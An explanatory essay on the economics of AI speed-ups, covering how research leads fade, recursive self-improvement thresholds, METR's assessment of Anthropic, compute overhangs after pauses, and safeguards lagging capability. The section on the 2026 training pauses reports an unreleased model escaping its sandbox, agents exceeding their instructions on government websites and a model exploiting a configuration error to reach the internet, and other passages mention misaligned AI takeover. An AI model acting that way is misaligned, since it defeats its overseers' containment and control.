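Growth economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones used in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new ideas per year = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

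*A* is the stock of existing ideas, or the level of technology. *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant that measures how productive research is.

The exponent *λ* describes how the rate of discovery changes when more people work at once. Twice as many researchers find twice as many new ideas if *λ* is 1, but only about 1.4 times as many if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because some of them make the same discovery independently.

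The exponent *φ* measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, earlier ideas help; if it is zero, they make no difference; and if it is negative, the easy ideas have gone and the rest are harder to find. When *φ* is 1, a constant research input produces constant percentage growth in technology. When it is below 1, percentage growth slows as technology improves, unless research input keeps rising.

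Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues documented this slowdown in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can still speed up in calendar time when improvements get harder, if research effort grows fast enough.

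In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the equation to AI. Their *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. They report that *φ* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that estimates for AI software are also below 1.

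### What one extra advance does to later dates

A head start in AI can last even if *φ* is low. Suppose research input is constant, so the pace of progress depends only on the present level of technology. Going from level 1 to level 2 takes four years, from 2 to 3 takes two years, and from 3 to 4 takes one. If researchers start at level 2 instead, they have the same technology and input they would otherwise have had four years later, so they progress from there at the same pace. Level 3 arrives after two years instead of six, and level 4 after three instead of seven.

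When the pace of progress depends only on the present level of technology, skipping a step brings every later level forward by the time that step would have taken. Skipping a first step of four years gives a lasting four-year lead, even if progress is speeding up. If the steps took one, two and four years instead, skipping the first would save one year, and that lead would last even though progress was slowing down.

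A steeper curve widens the gap in technology but not the gap in dates. If technology doubles every year, a world with a one-year lead might be 1 unit ahead at first, then 2, 4 and 8, but it would still be only one year ahead.

The result changes if research input grows for reasons unrelated to the advance. In the simplest case, *φ* is 0, *λ* is 1, input doubles every year and progress starts at 1 unit a year. After *t* years, the world has made (2^*t* − 1)/ln 2 units of progress. If it also receives a gift of 1 unit at the start, its lead is the extra time that the world without the gift needs to reach the same level, which is log₂(1 + 0.693/2^*t*) years.

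| Years after the gift | Pace of progress, in units a year | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 months |
| 1 | 2 | 5 months |
| 2 | 4 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 8 | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 32 | 11 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 hours |

The lead starts at nine months instead of twelve because research speeds up during the first year. The world with the gift stays exactly one unit ahead, but researchers need less and less time to produce a unit.

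The lead fades in the same way for other values of *φ*. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A*^*φ* leaves only technology on one side and only research effort on the other, so getting from one level of technology to another takes the same total effort whenever people do it. An advance therefore saves a fixed amount of effort. If *λ* is 1 and an advance saves 1,000 researcher-years, the lead is a year when the field has 1,000 researchers but only about six weeks once it has 8,000.

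Forethought estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, with *λ* at 1, a lead would take about 14 years to halve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input in AI has tripled each year. At that rate, a lead would halve in less than eight months, so a head start in AI would fade far faster than one in most other fields.

But this holds only if the extra input would have come anyway. Better AI could instead raise the input itself, by earning money that buys more chips or by doing some of the research. *R* would then depend on *A*, so the pace would again depend only on the level of technology. The world with the gift would keep its whole lead, because it would have better technology sooner and so get the extra input sooner too.

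AI probably grows both from outside input and from its own progress. Suppose input triples every year and a discovery gives the world a six-month lead. If all the growth comes from outside, the lead shrinks to about nine days after three years. If outside growth and AI's own progress each multiply input by 1.73 a year, about five and a half weeks remain. If all the growth comes from AI's own progress, the lead is still six months. These figures assume that input responds at once, which is too optimistic, because getting better software early does not also provide the chips that people would have built by the time they discovered it themselves.

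### One-off advances and lasting gains in productivity

The gift considered so far is a single advance. A tool that permanently makes every researcher 10 per cent more productive raises *θ* instead. If the pace of progress depends only on the level of technology, the world then makes eleven years' worth of progress every ten years, and its lead over a world without the tool grows by about five weeks a year without limit.

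If outside growth doubles input every year, as in the table, the lead from the same tool grows towards a limit of about seven weeks, because outside growth takes only that long to raise input by 10 per cent.

Most real tools have a shorter effect. A coding assistant raises productivity above what it would have been only until somebody else would have built an equally good one. After that, only the extra work people did in the meantime remains, which is a one-off advance. Whether AI permanently changes the pace of AI research therefore depends on whether each improvement leads to further ones.

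### How AI feeds back into AI research

Cunningham and colleagues measure this feedback with elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then adding *φ* for the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones.

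Suppose *φ* is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in algorithms makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability makes discovery 0.2 per cent faster. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, percentage growth slows if outside inputs stay constant. A total of 1 would keep growth steady, and a total above 1 would speed it up with no increase in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration.

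To see which side of this line AI is on, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

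The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

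The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The 15 per cent threshold comes partly from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year. With that figure in the same formula, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

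Whether a head start lasts depends on where the growth in research input comes from, not on whether progress can accelerate without outside help. Even if the total is only 0.8, below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a one-off advance keeps its full lead as long as no input grows independently of technological progress.

### Reports from inside the companies

Much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023–2025, then using agents that could write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its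 AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

OpenAI's figures also rise steeply. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026). In July the company said the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research and doesn't measure progress.

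Staff estimates of their own productivity are not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the survey's framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The assessment is the best outside evidence so far. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident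 that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR cautioned that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

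The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tasks also have clear right answers, so they suit AI better than much real work does.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it and have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted this drawback, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

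### A single jump or a faster pace

These figures could reflect a one-off advance or a lasting change. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, writes that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested a one-time jump in progress from a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview. Such a jump would make later models arrive some months earlier without shortening the gaps between them.

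Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but argues that the pattern no longer fits once METR's data on newer, unreleased models are included. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is reasonable, but a year is a short time, and several ordinary advances in a row could look like a lasting change.

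Anthropic's position also changed. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already reached it.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. So by late 2026 Anthropic expected a doubling but had not claimed to see one in a released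 model.

Tests of AI working alone show more modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and the models made only small contributions.

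In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents that do AI research to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it brings in a batch of apples early, but people still have to pick the high ones. Similarly, agents that can make only the easier discoveries would produce a one-off advance. Progress would stay faster only if better models kept making harder discoveries.

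The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would exceed the threshold of 15 per cent per index point if the two models were less than about five points apart. But the threshold applies to total research effort, which includes computing power and rises by less than an individual's output.

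On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a policy that includes both a one-off delay and a recurring one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company put off training its next base model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. If all of Anthropic's progress had depended on that base model, and its pace depended only on its own technology, the first delay would push back everything that followed by the same amount. The 14-day wait slows research again with every new model, but by less than 14 days each time, because staff can still use the previous one. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check that the company follows the 14-day rule.

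Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The figures leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, but if other companies published them too, it would be easier to compare how fast each company is progressing.

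### Whether computing power limits software progress

AI can speed up coding without speeding up everything else that research needs. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and coding and five for running experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, and speeding them up further can't get it below five. Researchers could reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing better ones or running smaller ones.

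Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether extra research labour can replace computing power. Their results were inconclusive, because labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their model but not in another, which allowed for experiments that grow along with the best AI models.

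Some new algorithms may also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute.

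If compute and algorithmic efficiency both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising efficiency alone to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then rises to 200, capability reaches 40,000 with the better algorithms but only 20,000 without them. In this model, a software breakthrough like this one adds nothing until there are more chips. If it doesn't affect when those chips arrive, it can't bring forward anything that also needs more of them.

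Bottlenecks can also cut an acceleration short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on a chip. If this code already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Further progress then depends on parts of training that AI may be worse at improving, such as the design of the model.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted much of the relevant analysis, and a company whose computing power is growing quickly may not notice a limit that would appear if the growth stopped. METR's finding is therefore good evidence about progress in 2027 under present plans, but weaker evidence about whether software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

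How much of a head start in AI survives therefore depends heavily on why the stock of chips grows. Part of that growth comes from AI's own success. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors still fund most of these companies' spending. But investors also respond to what AI can do, so an earlier advance would probably bring some of their money forward.

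Chip factories, power stations and building permits respond more slowly, if at all. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in America. A better algorithm does little to make these inputs available sooner, so a lead in AI will probably shrink. It should shrink more slowly than the yearly tripling of research input would imply, and more slowly still if AI comes to do more of the research.

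## How later progress can cancel an earlier speed-up

Between 2017 and early 2021, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He hoped this would help make AI safe. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which drew enormous attention and money to AI, and critics said his safety research had brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his research on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

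To estimate how much an advance changed later dates, we have to subtract what other people would have done anyway and add whatever its success led them to do. The result can be as small as a few days, even for a method behind such a successful product.

### What others would have done anyway

If another team would have made the same advance four months later, the first team brought it forward by only four months. Technologies that depend on it arrive at most about four months sooner as a result, and less if the lead fades. This effect, called replacement, is strong only if other people were able to do the work and had a reason to. In the Poisson model of co-discovery, this means that the project had a high expected number of discoverers.

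Measuring replacement requires knowing when the second team would have finished without the first. The actual date can be earlier or later than that, because rivals may copy a published result or drop the problem once somebody has solved it. The best evidence comes from teams that worked in secret, or from records like the confidential database of protein structures.

Christiano thought RLHF was easy to replace. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and developers had cruder ways to fix obvious problems. As RLHF became more valuable, more people would also have had a reason to develop it.

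Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This is fair evidence against quick replacement, although other labs had less reason to hurry before ChatGPT showed how large the market was.

In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was often hostile to users. Habryka cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which suggested to him that the next best method did not produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. One chatbot can't settle whether another method could have replaced RLHF, especially when outsiders could only guess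 how it was trained.

### The money that followed ChatGPT

A visible success can also attract investors and rivals, which can have a larger effect than the advance itself. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable, but was probably willing to accept it once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft. The extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of that total.

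He guessed that a one-year increase of this size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities, or AGI) by less than a week. Doing 2 to 5 per cent more research in a year adds roughly 1 to 2.5 weeks of work. Diminishing returns and a fading lead would make AGI arrive sooner by less than that, so his guess is plausible.

Overall, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as most AI investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. He was also worried about the number of new competitors, whatever the effect on when AGI arrives.

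Investment of this kind adds to a speed-up only if the money would otherwise have come later or not at all. Christiano argued that ChatGPT attracted so much attention because people had underestimated language models, and that GPT-4 would probably have corrected this if ChatGPT hadn't. He suggested asking how many dollars came earlier, and how much earlier. Ten billion dollars that arrives four months early has a much smaller effect than ten billion that would never have come. Investment plans written before ChatGPT would help distinguish these cases, but a rise in spending afterwards would not.

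Christiano also objected that if GPT-3, good chips, Google's decisions and ChatGPT each get credit for effects this large, the total comes to far more than the variation in investment that needs explaining. Another commenter replied that such estimates needn't add up to the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each founder's effect is one whole company, and their effects add up to two companies, though there is only one. So we can't work out how much a whole field has sped up AI by adding up its members' estimates of their own effects.

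Christiano attributed much of the disagreement to a general difference in outlook. He thinks underlying conditions matter more, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance. Their disagreement about this one product is an example of the wider dispute over whether technology follows a single path.

### Using up the easy gains

People who make an advance now can't make it again later. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million when developers could raise $1 billion for it, and the amount they can raise doubles every year. If something persuades them to spend the full amount at once, the next run is ten times as large. After that, spending can only double each year, reaching $8 billion in the third year. Had they instead approached the limit gradually over those three years, they would have more than quadrupled their spending each year and reached the same $8 billion. The early push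 makes the runs before the third year larger but changes nothing from then on.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a similar argument among the reasons people give for moving fast. If the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year, pushing ahead now may make later progress slower. Powerful AI would arrive at about the same time, but people would spend longer with AI that is advanced enough to learn from and not yet catastrophic. Grace finds this plausible but says it could be wrong.

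The argument works only if there is a limit that the speed-up doesn't move, and developers would have reached it anyway. Harder remaining ideas aren't enough, because a lead can last even while progress slows. We could test the argument by comparing what developers spend with what they could raise, then checking whether growth falls below its old rate after a burst of spending.

### A two-year pause and what follows

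The same mechanism can work against a delay. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that allows a sudden catch-up once a delay ends. Idle chip hours are lost, but the number of chips can keep growing while developers are barred from using them all for one large training run.

*Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back up to it when the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

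A simple example shows why the supply of chips matters. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and in January 2030 the largest run uses 1 unit. Governments then ban larger runs for two years. When the ban ends, developers can grow their largest run at most ninefold a year, because they need time to adapt their software and connect more chips.

| January | No pause | Only training pauses | Chip growth also slows | Chip growth also stops |
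|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2031 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2032 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2033 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 2034 | 81 | 81 | 27 | 9 |
| 2035 | 243 | 243 | 81 | 27 |
| Lasting delay | – | none | one year | two years |

If the ban pauses training but doesn't slow chip growth, developers have nine times as much computing power in 2032 as their last run used. They are a year behind in 2033 and back on the old path in 2034. In the next column, developers order fewer chips, so the available computing power only triples over the two years of the ban. They catch up partly, but every later run is a year late. If chip growth stops completely, there is no overhang and the full two-year delay remains.

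Catching up also changes how long people have at each stage. When only training pauses, runs later grow from 1 unit to 81 in two years instead of four. People get two extra years with the weakest models and two fewer with the stronger ones that follow. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. If he is right, the two years gained are less useful for safety work than the two years lost.

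The example probably exaggerates the catch-up. Stein-Perlman points out that a huge training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and the developers in the example have skipped several of these steps. But the example also leaves out better algorithms, which would add to the catch-up. If researchers kept improving algorithms in small experiments during the ban, the first large run afterwards would benefit from two years of improvements at once.

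An overhang therefore occurs only if chips or algorithms keep improving during the delay, and either the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Stein-Perlman suggests measuring the overhang by how many orders of magnitude developers could quickly increase their training compute. In the example, the overhang is just under one order of magnitude when only training pauses, and about half an order of magnitude when chip growth slows.

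Some recent proposals limit more than training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a cap and a rising tax on all the computing power that companies use for research, with a limit on individual training runs only as a backstop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before they use it for AI research. Unlike a pause with a fixed end, these rules could stay in force and change gradually, so less delayed progress would build up.

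### Grace's case and Shah's objection

Grace argued that people worried about AI should at least seriously consider slowing it down. She accepted that this might gain only a couple of years, but thought even that could be very valuable. A one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and it would help if even a tiny fraction of that went into useful safety or policy work. Governments and public opinion can also change a lot in a year. She suspected that people were treating any temporary delay as worthless.

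Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that slowing AI would increase overhangs in computing power and algorithms, making it easier for a future misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) to take over. This objection would apply even if developers did not catch up. If a dangerous system arrived two years late, there would be more chips for it to run on, nine times as many at the growth rate in the example.

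Shah also argued that a slowdown would mainly slow the more careful developers. For instance, new rules might bind companies that say they are building AGI, but not companies that do similar work and say they are building powerful tools. Here too, others would take over the work, but they would be less careful.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs, in which progress pauses for an outside reason and then catches up. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

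AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other restrictions, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere. The input may also develop more slowly without its main customers. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is a major market for advanced chips, so the "chip growth also slows" column probably describes a long pause better than the column where only training pauses.

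This is a good argument against treating full catch-up as certain, but the historical evidence is thin. There are few cases where an outside cause paused a technology, its main input kept improving, and the pause later ended completely. AI Impacts also notes that land speed records attract little money, so the jet-powered car may have come later than a similar advance would have in a more important field. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, AI developers would have a much stronger reason to use idle chips quickly.

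Shah's point about algorithms is harder to check. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* argued that a cap on computing power would push researchers towards much more efficient methods, some of which might also work well in large runs once the cap ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this because developers already have strong incentives to look for such methods, but he said he wasn't confident. We could test the reader's argument by checking whether researchers who can't get more chips find better algorithms than those who can.

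### Restrictions after accidents

A speed-up can also provoke restrictions that delay progress by more time than the speed-up saved. Suppose a new AI system arrives six months early and causes an accident, and governments respond by banning further work for a year. The next system then arrives six months late, if neither the accident nor the ban would otherwise have happened. If the same system would have caused the same accident six months later, the ban would also have come six months later, and the six-month gain would remain. So backlash reverses a speed-up only if haste makes accidents more likely or makes the response to them harsher.

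The best way to measure the effect of restrictions would be to compare places that imposed them with similar places that didn't. A change in the trend after new rules is weaker evidence, because other things may have changed too. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until increasing safety regulation reversed the trend and construction costs rose dramatically.

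Restrictions can also outlast the pause that led to them. In 1974, American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but under strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the pause.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 several incidents involving AI agents led OpenAI to restrict its own work, and Anthropic later postponed a training run without an incident.

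| Pause | What the company stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company said its largest planned run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

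Accounts differ on what led to the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* described a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI spent the pause testing and repairing its defences, and restarted training on 1 October.

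No public evidence shows that either pause caused a lasting delay or was followed by a catch-up. By early December, OpenAI was supplying its Astra and Sol 6.2 models to a coding platform owned by SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). This shows that OpenAI still had new models to sell, but it doesn't show when they would have been ready without the pauses. Benchmarks would hardly help, because on a test where the best score rises by 15 points a year, 11 days of progress amounts to less than half a point.

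Such short pauses are unlikely to affect chip orders, so developers could probably make up some of the lost time. But the safeguards that followed the September pause may have a longer effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during this training. If that makes training slower or less useful, the effect will last long after the 11-day pause, much as the rules on DNA research outlasted the original pause in that field. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

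Anthropic's delay is longer. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the model's capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei said that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. This is a forecast by the person who ordered the delay, so it isn't yet evidence of how much Anthropic will catch up.

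A delay at one company also delays the whole field less if its rivals keep going. If the leading developer pauses for six weeks and the next is three weeks behind, the most advanced AI in the world arrives at most three weeks late. Clark's *Import AI 467* reproduces a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies say that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole frontier.

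Anthropic could make its delay more informative by publishing the size and date of both the run it had planned for November and the run it eventually starts. A larger run than planned would suggest that Anthropic had caught up by using chips that arrived during the delay. A run of the planned size, followed by models that were also about six weeks late, would suggest that the delay had lasted.

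## Why speeding up AI also changes its direction

When Anthropic delayed its next flagship model, it also moved engineers to safety work. If the plan works, the model will arrive later, with better safeguards than it would otherwise have had. The delay would then have changed the model as well as its release date, and speeding up development also changes both.

AI development involves many things that can change separately, including how capable the systems are, how well people can control them and how far laws and workplaces have adapted. Speeding up one of these leads to combinations the world would otherwise never have reached. The word "acceleration" misses this because it suggests a single path on which the world reaches the same points sooner.

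### Two quantities instead of one

Suppose capability and safeguards both start at zero and each gain one unit a year. Both reach level 5 in year 5. If a discovery at the start adds one unit of capability and nothing else, capability reaches level 5 in year 4, when safeguards are only at level 4.

A time shift of one year would put both capability and safeguards at 5 in year 4. That can't happen here, because the two are never equal on the new course, as they always were on the old one. To produce a time shift, the discovery would have to add a unit of safeguards as well.

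A defender of speed can reply that safeguards may improve faster once researchers have stronger systems to study. This is plausible, since nobody could study how chatbots mislead people before there were chatbots. The effect on the example depends on how the stronger systems help:

| How safeguards improve | Safeguards at level 5 without the discovery (year 5) | Safeguards at level 5 with it (year 4) |
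|---|---|---|
| One unit a year | 5 | 4 |
| One unit a year, then two once capability reaches 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Not at all until capability reaches 1, then one unit a year | 4 | 4 |
| One unit a year, plus half of any gap behind capability | 5 | 4.9 |

Safeguards at level 5 are much better in the second row than in the first. If 5 units are enough to make level 5 safe, the reply succeeds. But the discovery still leaves safeguards one unit lower than they would have been, because stronger systems would have helped researchers in the slower world too, and those researchers would have had an extra year to work on safety before reaching level 5.

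How much a jump reduces safeguards therefore depends on which year it skips. In the third row, researchers can do nothing useful until capability reaches 1, so they lose nothing by getting there at once. A later jump can be worse. If the discovery in the second row instead took capability from 3 to 4 in year 3, level 5 would arrive in year 4 with safeguards at 5 instead of 7. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that most useful safety work requires systems close to dangerous should worry less about early speed-ups and more about late ones.

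The last row is the second most favourable to speed, after the third. In this row, a shortfall attracts extra effort, so the gap halves every year and the jump gradually turns into a time shift. Even so, capability passes level 2 when safeguards are at 1.5. Nobody can measure safeguards in units like these, so we can't use the example to work out which row AI is in. But it does show that the reply needs more support than the claim that stronger systems help safety research.

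### The first future within reach

Grace (2024) argued in *The first future and the best future* that the direction of AI would matter even without a risk of extinction. There are many possible futures with AI, and she thinks there is a good chance that the initial direction affects the long-term path. The systems people build now will shape the next ones, and those will shape the ones after.

Grace's example compares systems like GPT with brain emulations, which would be computer models of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. If the first AI with roughly human abilities were a brain emulation, she would expect a quite different sequence of events. She doesn't describe that sequence, but some differences are easy to imagine. Emulations might start with a person's memories and motives, and courts would soon have to decide whether they had rights. Improving emulations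 would depend on brain scanning and neuroscience, while improving language models depends on data and chips.

Grace argues that people who put speed before care are asking for "the first future to which there is a path". The post compares our position to a rare plateau from which humanity could climb very different hills.

Speeding up AI affects which kind of system gets built, because the quickest route to powerful AI usually starts from whatever already works best. A developer in a hurry will improve language models, even if another kind of system would be easier to understand in twenty years. But a developer who takes twice as long to improve the same language models still ends up with the same kind of system. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for other routes or to learn which ones to avoid.

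The argument also requires early choices to last, and the short post offers no evidence that they do. The historical record is mixed. Railways kept Stephenson's gauge, but drivers are now leaving petrol after about a century. Early choices in AI might last because research ideas that suit existing chips have an advantage, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery. The New Savanna blogger, who reposted Grace's argument, suggested another reason, which is that heavy investment in language models leaves less money for other designs and produces a generation of researchers who know little else. That would be hard to correct, because somebody would have to teach the alternatives.

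This is a reasonable worry, though some of the investment would help other designs too. A company that gave up on language models would still have its power supply and buildings, and probably many of its engineers.

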